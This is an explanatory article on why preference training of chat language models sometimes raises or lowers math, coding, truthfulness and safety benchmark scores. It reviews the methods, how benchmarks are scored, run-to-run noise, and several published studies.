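# Why training on chat preferences sometimes improves math and safety scores

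## What chat-preference training is and how side effects are measured

Chat-preference training is a late stage in building a conversational language model. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, collect pairs of answers to everyday prompts, have people or another model choose the better answer in each pair, and train the model to favour answers like the chosen ones. The prompts are mostly requests for explanations, drafts, advice and summaries, but scores on math, programming and safety tests often change too. A spillover is a change, good or bad, in the score on a test whose subject the training did not target. For example, NVIDIA saw math scores rise after a preference stage that had no math prompts.

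A higher math score can mean that the model reasons better, that its answers have become shorter or easier for a scoring program to parse, or that its training data included the test questions. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of what the training changes and how the test scores answers.

### From raw text to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It learns to do this during pretraining, from a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it returned a list of further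 story assignments.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first fix. It trains the model to imitate good answers to a set of prompts. For InstructGPT, an assistant that Ouyang's team built from GPT-3, the set had about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by contractors.

Comparing two answers is quicker than writing a good one, so the next stage uses preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other marked rejected. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists language models and votes on online comments as other common sources of preferences.

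A preference pair records which of two answers the rater preferred, but not why. An answer that won because its arithmetic was right is recorded the same way as one that won because it was friendlier or more neatly laid out.

### Reward models and RLHF

The older way to use such pairs goes through a reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

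P(A over B) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

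Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a judge. The language model writes its own answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, normally the SFT model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers that π writes. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from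 collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov's team showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would take a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

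r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β · (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected)),

where the log-ratio of an answer is log(π / π₀), the change in its log-probability since training began.

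In this example, β = 0.1 and the pair is partway through training. The log-ratio of the chosen answer is +2, so the model gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The log-ratio of the rejected answer is −3, so its probability is about a twentieth of what the reference model gives it. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero. The pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−margin), which has also fallen, from 0.50 to 0.38. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest weights.

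The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss as any other pair with a gap of 5, even though the chosen answer has become less likely than before training. The loss also has no term for subject matter. Each update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so a few hundred thousand chat pairs would probably change its math ability at least slightly, and only the direction of that change needs explaining.

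### Rewards from a checker

Unlike chat-preference training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. It keeps the rest of the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, sets the reward at 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The RLVR prompts included the training questions of two math tests, GSM8K and MATH, so gains on those tests are targeted rather than spillovers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this stage raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6 and MATH from 42.0 to 43.7.

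Some training pipelines combine chat-preference training with reasoning training. The last reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model, aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), that stage combined preference rewards from a model with rule-based rewards for reasoning. A math gain from that stage would be weak evidence of spillover from preference training, since part of the reward was for math.

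Theory also gives a reason to expect preference training to hurt math performance. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) point out that a comparison records which answer won but not by how much. An approach that is slightly worse on most questions but far better on a few can therefore have the highest total quality and still lose most of its comparisons. They argue that RLHF tends to suppress careful reasoning with a lot of backtracking for this reason, because it looks clumsy beside a clean, direct solution. They prove that for any pretrained model and any preference-learning method, there is some goal on which the method falls far short of the best reachable model, even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. This worst-case result does not predict how a particular dataset will affect a particular test score, but it makes the reported math gains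 more surprising.

### What the tests contain

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and judged solutions by the final answer alone, so a solution can count as correct despite flawed reasoning. They also found that a 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer without intermediate steps. Chat training might well encourage a model to write out its steps, which can raise its score considerably.

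*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Models that year scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and their accuracy fell when they wrote out a solution before answering, so the value of written steps depends on the model. Many recent studies of reasoning use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has only 30 questions a year, each with an integer answer.

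The usual test for code is HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). It has 164 hand-written Python problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes every unit test for its problem. Each problem has only 7.7 tests on average, so wrong programs can pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes HumanEval+, a version with about 80 times as many tests. Scores on it were up to 19.3% lower with one attempt per problem and up to 28.9% lower with a hundred.

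TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found that the largest models of the time were generally the least truthful, because they had picked up popular errors from human text. Studies score models on it in different ways, and the results are not interchangeable. Some have people rate written answers. Others use a multiple-choice form, in which the model writes nothing and is scored on the probabilities it gives to the listed options.

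Safety tests mostly count refusals. The Tülu 3 team used 321 harmful requests from a test set called HarmBench and had a second model, WildGuard, classify each response as a refusal or not. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. XSTest also tests for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. It has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as questions with violent figures of speech, so a model that refuses everything scores only 44%. A gain on a safety test means little unless over-refusal is measured too.

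### How an answer becomes a score

To score a math solution, a program has to find the final answer in the model's text. In the original MATH setup, the program looks inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around the final answer, standardizes the notation and compares the result with the answer key. If the model leaves out the box, a correct solution scores zero. The Tülu 3 team found that models often ignored the output format even when the prompt included worked examples. They wrote a more forgiving rule that tries three ways of locating the answer, which sometimes raised MATH scores by up to 10 points. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports differences of up to 5% on MATH between published scoring programs.

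The share of responses with no readable answer is worth measuring separately from accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on models trained to reason in Greek, calls this share the fallback rate. One of its models reasoned in Greek as intended but left out the requested answer line in 70% of its responses. A small amount of training on format cut that to 26%. Judged by accuracy alone, the model would have seemed unable to do the problems.

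Answer length affects scores because every test run has a token limit. In *DoubtLess* (2026), a study of more efficient reasoning, the limit for AIME is 32,768 tokens, and a run that hits it before the reasoning ends scores zero. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens in published AIME results. Reasoning models can write 18,000 tokens on a single AIME question, so under a tight limit, training that only made answers shorter would raise the score.

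Then there is the number of attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen's team estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 samples and 2 correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is already 0.78. Their code model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. The gap between those figures is ability that the model has but does not show reliably. If training lifts pass@1 and leaves pass@100 alone, it has probably made the model more consistent without teaching it to solve new problems. The choice of k can also hide an effect. The Tülu 3 team report HumanEval at pass@10, where a gain in single-try reliability would partly disappear.

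These scores are noisy. A single AIME question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert's team ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random sampling seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across their small tests. Changing the hardware moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points. The team recommends averaging at least ten runs. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a different training method, concludes that a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise. Pass@k is no more reliable on so few questions. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for a small Qwen model on AIME 2026 with three seeds and eight samples per question for each seed. Average accuracy ranged from 33.3% to 35.8%, while pass@8 ranged from 53.3% to 66.7%.

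### The alignment tax and the first gains

The first well-known side effects were lower scores on other tasks. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, yet RLHF had lowered its scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang's team called this loss of ability from making a model behave as people want an "alignment tax". They mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, which reduced the losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. A larger KL penalty worked less well because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

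The same model also improved on tasks that were rare in its training data. It answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3 and could follow instructions in other languages, though more than 96% of its training data was English. These improvements were shown in a handful of selected examples and were not scored.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, on crowdworkers' choices in open conversation. They then averaged each model's scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. RLHF lowered the average score of small models, severely in some cases, but raised it for the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA. Size may not fully explain the difference,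 because the conversations came from 52-billion-parameter models and so resembled what the large models would have written.

Their code experiment is closer to a clean test of spillover. They took models already fine-tuned on Python and applied the usual conversational RLHF, whose data contained almost no code. HumanEval scores fell for small models and rose for large ones. For the largest model, they searched ten sampling settings for the best result at each k, and RLHF scored higher at every k from 1 to 100. The gains were modest, and the model without RLHF scored slightly higher than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples. When the prompt contained buggy code, which usually lowers performance, the RLHF models did no better than the models they started from. Bai's team supposed that RLHF had improved general instruction following.

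They also found a conflict within the preference data. Reward models trained only on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Larger reward models handled a mixture of the two better.

### Five candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed five explanations for spillovers. More than one can be true of the same training run.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
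|---|---|
| Shared helpfulness direction: one internal change makes answers more helpful, correct and safe together | Math, truthfulness and safety scores rise together, even when the data covers none of them |
| Elicitation: the model uses more reliably an ability it already had | Pass@1 rises and pass@k at large k barely moves; a good prompt gives much of the same gain |
| Format effects: answers become shorter, better laid out or easier to extract | The gain shrinks under a forgiving extraction rule and a generous token limit |
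| Hidden subject content: the "general" prompts, or the reward model's own training data, include math or safety material | The gain disappears when developers remove that material from both |
| Contamination: the test questions or their answers were in the training data | The gain appears on old tests and not on ones written after the data was collected |

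## Fourteen preference datasets tested on one model

One way to separate the five explanations is to hold the model fixed and change only the preference data. Ivison and colleagues did this with Tülu 2 13B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from Meta's Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning. They used DPO to train a fresh copy on each of 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of one dataset separately, and gave every copy the same 11 tests. Tülu 2 is far weaker than current models, so the results are most useful as a historical baseline.

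The datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs. Six held human judgements, two used votes from web forums, and six came from language models. Only one, PRM800k, consisted of math solutions. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 prompts, with answers from 17 models and scores from GPT-4. In its "fine-grained" version, the preferred answer is the one with the higher average across separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. HH-RLHF is the data on helpfulness and harmlessness that Bai's team at Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors give the same prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

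The reasoning score averages GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles in logic and language. The safety score averages XSTest, which penalizes both unsafe compliance and needless refusal, and ToxiGen, which uses prompts designed to elicit hateful text.

| Preference data | Reasoning | Safety | Coding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT start) | 47.8 | 91.8 | 45.1 | 55.4 |
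| UltraFeedback (fine-grained) | 50.9 | 91.9 | 45.9 | 55.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 46.0 | 93.1 | 43.6 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 50.4 | 58.1 | 37.7 | 55.7 |

Factual knowledge hardly changed, and all 14 copies scored between 54.7 and 55.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Reasoning changed a little more, with seven datasets raising it, six lowering it and one leaving it unchanged. The large gains were in instruction following (up to 8.6 points) and truthfulness (up to 12.7 points, after training on a version of UltraFeedback without its TruthfulQA questions).

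### Reasoning up, safety down

The Chatbot Arena result is the hardest to explain with a shared helpfulness direction, which predicts that reasoning and safety rise and fall together. The 2024 Arena data raised reasoning by 2.6 points and cut safety by 33.7. An earlier Arena dataset from 2023 had a similar effect, with reasoning at 50.2 and safety at 67.3. Across all 14 runs, the correlation between the two scores is −0.54. Without the two Arena datasets, it is −0.14, which is close to zero.

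The hypothesis might still hold if Arena votes train a model both to give better answers and to comply with any request. That may well be what happens, and the team suspects that Arena voters tend to prefer more toxic answers. But the hypothesis would then no longer predict how chat data affects safety scores. It also would not explain why coding scores fell by 7.4 points on the same data that raised reasoning scores.

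HH-RLHF appears to have the opposite effect, making answers safer and reasoning weaker. But when the team cut the dataset from 158,530 pairs to 60,908, the reasoning loss nearly disappeared, with a score of 47.6, almost the same as the starting model's. The same cut to Nectar, a synthetic dataset, lowered the reasoning score from 47.8 to 45.8.

UltraFeedback gave the best reasoning score, and the team split it up to find out why. The source of the prompts mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. Pairs with prompts from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, gave a reasoning score of 50.6, nearly the full gain, while pairs with prompts from Evol-Instruct gave no gain. Reasoning was 46.5 with answers from the strongest group of models and 47.3 with answers from the weakest. UltraFeedback also contains some math, since the team later took some of their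 math prompts from it, so its 3.1-point gain may not be entirely spillover.

### PPO and the larger reward model

The team compared DPO with PPO on five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. They used the same pairs both for DPO and to train the reward model for PPO. PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

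Two of those averages each depend on a single dataset. On Nectar, PPO led in reasoning by 5.4 points, while its average lead on the other four datasets was 0.3. The whole safety lead came from the 2023 Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. The coding lead is more convincing because PPO was ahead on all five datasets.

The team also noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems when the prompt gave no worked examples. They suggest that this habit may explain the reasoning gains, which would make the gains a case of elicitation. But they give no counts, and both of their reasoning tests put worked solutions in the prompt, eight for GSM8K and three for BIG-Bench Hard. Because every model could copy the format of those solutions, a habit of writing out steps unprompted should have helped less on these tests than on questions without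 examples.

Math improved more with a larger reward model. PPO on UltraFeedback prompts raised GSM8K from 46.0 to 53.0 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and to 58.0 with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same pairs. Switching to the larger reward model changed little else. The average over all test categories rose from 62.2 to 62.8, and judging from the reasoning averages, BIG-Bench Hard slipped from about 51 to about 50. The two runs also differed in more than reward model size, since the team used a weaker KL penalty with the larger one (β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05).

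More math in the training data did not reliably help. Reward models trained on a broader mixture that included PRM800k led to GSM8K scores of only 51.0 with the smaller reward model and 51.5 with the larger. Adding math and code prompts to the PPO stage raised GSM8K from 53.0 to 54.5 with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model but lowered it from 58.0 to 56.5 with the larger. Both results suggest that the gain did not come mainly from subject content hidden in the training data, although every run included some math.

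Elicitation has better support. In a separate test, the original SFT model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the team kept the one that the reward model scored highest. With the larger UltraFeedback reward model, this raised the GSM8K score from 46.0 to 67.0, well above what PPO achieved. The share of HumanEval+ problems solved with a single submitted program rose from 19.3% to 37.2%. Since the SFT model's weights had not changed, it could already write the correct solutions some of the time, and a reward model trained on general preference pairs could often pick them out.

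Optimizing harder for preferences eventually lowered math scores. Over three passes of PPO through the prompts, scores kept rising on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. Scores on GSM8K, a math test, peaked after one pass and then fell. Weakening the KL penalty too far also raised AlpacaEval 2 scores and lowered GSM8K scores.

### Lower math scores in the SimPO study

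Score drops were much more common in a second large comparison from the same year. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced a variant of DPO that rewards an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. They compared it with eight other methods on four starting models, using UltraFeedback prompts each time. The two "Base" models had received only simple SFT, while the two "Instruct" models were finished assistants from Mistral and Meta. GSM8K scores fell in 29 of the 36 combinations of method and model. The table shows three of the nine methods, including ORPO, which adds an imitation loss on the chosen answers.

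| Starting model | GSM8K before | After DPO | After SimPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base (7B) | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-Base (8B) | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct (8B) | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

The two studies broadly agree on other tests, with MMLU barely changing and TruthfulQA mostly rising, but they differ on math. DPO on UltraFeedback raised Tülu 2's reasoning score by 3.1 points but lowered Llama-3-Base's GSM8K score by 7.7 points, so knowing the dataset and method is not enough to predict whether math scores will rise or fall.

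One of several possible reasons Meng and colleagues offer is that the DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Two math solutions may differ by a single token, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5, and training that makes the wrong one less likely can also make the right one less likely. An imitation loss on the chosen answers should prevent this.

The figures support that explanation only in part. Six of the seven GSM8K gains came from methods with an imitation loss. But RRHF, which also has this loss, lowered Mistral-Base's score from 28.1 to 4.8, and ORPO lowered the scores of both Instruct models. In a later version of the Llama-3-Instruct experiment, adding the loss to SimPO raised GSM8K from 55.7 to 64.1, still below the model's starting score of 68.7. It also lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%.

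The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, accounts for much more of the drop. Under a different scoring setup, Llama-3-Instruct scored 78.5 on GSM8K and had a 26.0% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training. SimPO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat win rate to 44.6% and left GSM8K at 77.0. Doubling the rate raised the win rate to 53.7% but lowered GSM8K to 57.4. The lower rate therefore produced most of the chat gain while reducing the math score by 1.5 points.

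The starting model also matters. When the same team trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback prompts, its GSM8K score rose from 87.4 to 88.5 with DPO and stayed between 87.4 and 88.3 with SimPO at three learning rates. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose by 17 to 21 points. The team does not know why Gemma and Llama behaved so differently.

They also suspect the chat template, the set of markers that frames each turn of a conversation, because a test may use a different template from the one used in training. Format can produce differences of this size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.9% on GSM8K under a forgiving extraction rule and 10.7% under a strict one. But Llama-3-Instruct's score fell after SimPO training under two scoring setups, from 68.7 to 55.7 in one and from 78.5 to 57.4 in the other, so a quirk of one scoring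 program cannot explain both drops.

Even the chat gains may depend on the judge. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports a retest of the Llama-3-Base models that the SimPO team had released, using Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts. With the original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, DPO had raised the win rate from 3.3% to 15.9%. OpenAI has since retired that judge. With GPT-4.1 in its place, the SFT model scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%, and every other preference-trained model in the retest also scored below the SFT model. A lower math score after preference training therefore does not always come with better chat performance.

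### Run-to-run noise

Ivison and colleagues give one score per dataset and don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs. Their appendix happens to include a second PPO run with the same setup as their main UltraFeedback result, and the two overall averages are 61.7 and 62.2. That is a difference of 0.5 points, compared with the 0.7 points by which PPO beat DPO overall.

The GSM8K scores are probably noisier than they look. All the reported scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions instead of the full test set of 1,319. On 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the increase from 53.0 to 58.0 is a difference of ten questions. That comparison alone would prove little, but the larger reward model also did better with the mixed prompts and when choosing among 16 answers, so it probably does have an advantage,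 though how large is uncertain.

Retraining also adds noise. Li repeated DPO on Qwen models with different random seeds, using pairs built from GSM8K's training questions. The standard deviation of the GSM8K score was 0.6 points over three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.3 over five runs in another experiment at that size, and 2.0 over two runs at 3 billion parameters. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 3 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a larger effect in its Greek models, where changing only the training seed moved scores by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test.

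By that standard, most of the reasoning differences between the 14 datasets are too small to interpret individually. UltraFeedback's 3.1-point gain is borderline, and HH-RLHF's 1.8-point loss could easily be chance. The Arena safety losses of 24 and 34 points are far outside this range. Because reasoning did not fall to match, those losses are enough to argue against a single shared direction, even if the Arena reasoning gains were due to chance.

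The SimPO study's losses vary in the same way. Under DPO, Llama-3-Instruct's score fell from 68.7 to 49.8, which is 249 fewer correct answers out of 1,319 and far more than noise would produce. Mistral-Instruct's score fell by 0.2 to 5.2 points across all nine methods, but these losses are all measured from the same starting score. If that score was high by chance, all nine results would look like losses.

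### Preference training under domain shift

More recent work varies the distance between training and test data in a controlled way. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from one domain and tested them in a neighbouring one. They went from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime requests to requests about violence. They ran each transfer in one direction only and did not test math or code, so their results concern how far preferences carry over between conversational tasks.

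In summarization, a language model compared each summary with a human-written one. Llama trained with DPO on Reddit posts won 89.9% of comparisons on Reddit and 58.1% on news. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several of the model's own answers against their group average, it won 62.6% and 58.8%. The authors conclude that methods based on fixed pairs overspecialize. Yet DPO's much higher score on Reddit came with about the same score on news as GRPO's, and both models did far better there than the model with SFT alone, which won 36.1%.

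PPO was less stable. It lowered Llama's win rate on Reddit from 59.6% after SFT to 44.3%, although the PPO-trained model scored 59.7% on news. Training on the model's own answers therefore does not guarantee good results in the training data's domain.

DPO on engineering questions did little to make Llama more helpful, though its helpfulness seemed to carry over to cooking questions with almost no loss. On cooking questions, the trained model won about 61% of comparisons, the same as the untrained base model. The judge was also lenient about style. Karouzos and colleagues found that models often answered cooking questions like engineers, and when the researchers told the judge to mark this down, the DPO model's win rate fell to 57.6%.

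Safety scores depended heavily on the training method. At the start, 48.2% of OLMo's responses to the violence prompts passed an automated safety filter. DPO on cybercrime preferences raised that to 58.1%, while KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, raised it to 76.5%. DPO could also undo much of the gain from earlier safety training. After SFT on a stronger model's answers to violence prompts, 95.6% of OLMo's responses passed. Further DPO with those same answers as the preferred ones lowered that to 63.1%.

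## Learning from pairs of weak answers

Ivison and colleagues found that the strength of the models that wrote the answers made little difference to reasoning scores. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They proposed that the difference between two answers (the "delta") can teach a model more than either answer could on its own, so two poor answers can still be useful if one is better in an informative way.

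In their notation, μ(x, y) is the quality of answer y to prompt x, by whatever measure one cares about. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with μ(x, chosen) > μ(x, rejected), that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it hurts or at best does nothing.
2. Preference training on the pair takes the model beyond the quality of the chosen answer.

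If this is right, a math score could rise without a single math solution in the data that is better than the model's own.

The idea came from a pilot study. The team removed all UltraFeedback answers from models that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's average over eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. On MATH, the model scored 43.0 before either kind of training, 34.6 with SFT and 43.9 with DPO.

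### Bold headings and reversed pairs

To check that the gains came from the difference between the paired answers, the team first measured "quality" by counting the bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer when prompts asked for bolded sections. They trained it on 16,384 examples whose answers had a fixed number of headings.

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
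| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the number of headings in its training data. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two pushed the number far beyond anything in the data, until the model put nearly every word in bold. Reversed and equal pairs did not have this effect, so DPO training alone does not explain it. The overshoot is also a risk of the method, because nothing in the pairs indicated how many headings would be too many.

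Adding headings takes no new ability, so the second experiment used general answer quality instead. The team collected answers to 50,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. The chosen answers were therefore never better than what the 8B model could already write.

Its average rose by 0.4 points, from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight tests. Training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered the average by 0.7 points, and SFT on its own answers lowered it by 1.2. These effects are small, and the 0.4-point gain could easily be run-to-run noise. The 1.1-point gap between the normal and reversed pairs is better evidence. The 0.5-point gain on GSM8K is weak evidence because the team used GSM8K to choose the training settings.

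### Replacing GPT-4o with a 3B model

The main experiment was much larger and adapted the Tülu 3 recipe, which starts with 271,000 prompts, collects answers from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters, and has GPT-4o score them. Geng's team kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one in the same family. Their best pair came from Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with the 3B model's answers chosen over the 1.5B model's. No judge scored the answers, which saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees. Using small models also cut the computation for writing answers to about 6% of the original.

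| Preference data | GSM8K | MATH | TruthfulQA | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT start) | 76.0 | 31.2 | 46.8 | 79.8 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 57.7 | 81.7 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 52.1 | 78.1 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 54.2 | 81.1 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 84.2 | 42.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

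The 0.4-point lead over the original data is best treated as a tie, especially because the team kept the best of five random seeds (the Tülu 3 team had also picked the best of several). But GSM8K scores rose by 7.4 points and MATH scores by 11.4, far more than run-to-run noise would explain. Both gains are also larger than those from Tülu 3's later RLVR stage, which targeted math directly.

The result does not depend much on who labels the pairs. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "the bigger model's answer is better" on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on them gave an average of 62.9. The result is also not specific to Tülu. On OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another Allen Institute model, the Qwen pairs raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's original preference data raised it to 54.8. The original data did better on GSM8K, raising the score from 73.5 to 83.1, compared with 80.6 for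 the Qwen pairs.

### How weak were the teachers, and how much was math?

"Weak" describes a model's average score over 11 tests, but on math, the teachers (the models that wrote the answers) were often stronger than the student.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Student (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 76.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 77.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 39.2 | 27.2 |
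| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.7 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 21.1 |

The MATH result is therefore poor evidence for learning from weak answers. Qwen 3B already scored twice as high as the student, and the model that wrote the rejected answers was also ten points ahead of it. The student ended at 42.6, far below Qwen 3B, so ordinary learning from a stronger model could explain its score.

GSM8K is a much better example. The student finished 5.7 points above Qwen 3B. When it trained on pairs that favored Qwen 1.5B's answers over Qwen 0.5B's, it gained 3.8 points, even though Qwen 1.5B scored almost ten points below the student. That gain must have come from something other than copying better solutions.

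The math gain may still not be spillover, because the prompts included math. Geng and colleagues do not break the 271,000 prompts down by subject, but one of their sample pairs is a word problem about cupcakes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later Allen Institute model family, does so for a related set of 200,000 preference prompts. Of these, 19,370 (9.7%) came from math sources, mostly Tülu 3's own synthetic math prompts. If the Tülu 3 preference set had a similar share, the full Qwen dataset would contain about 26,000 math pairs, three times the number of problems in GSM8K. So the run is good evidence about learning from weak answers, but much weaker evidence about the effect of chat data on math.

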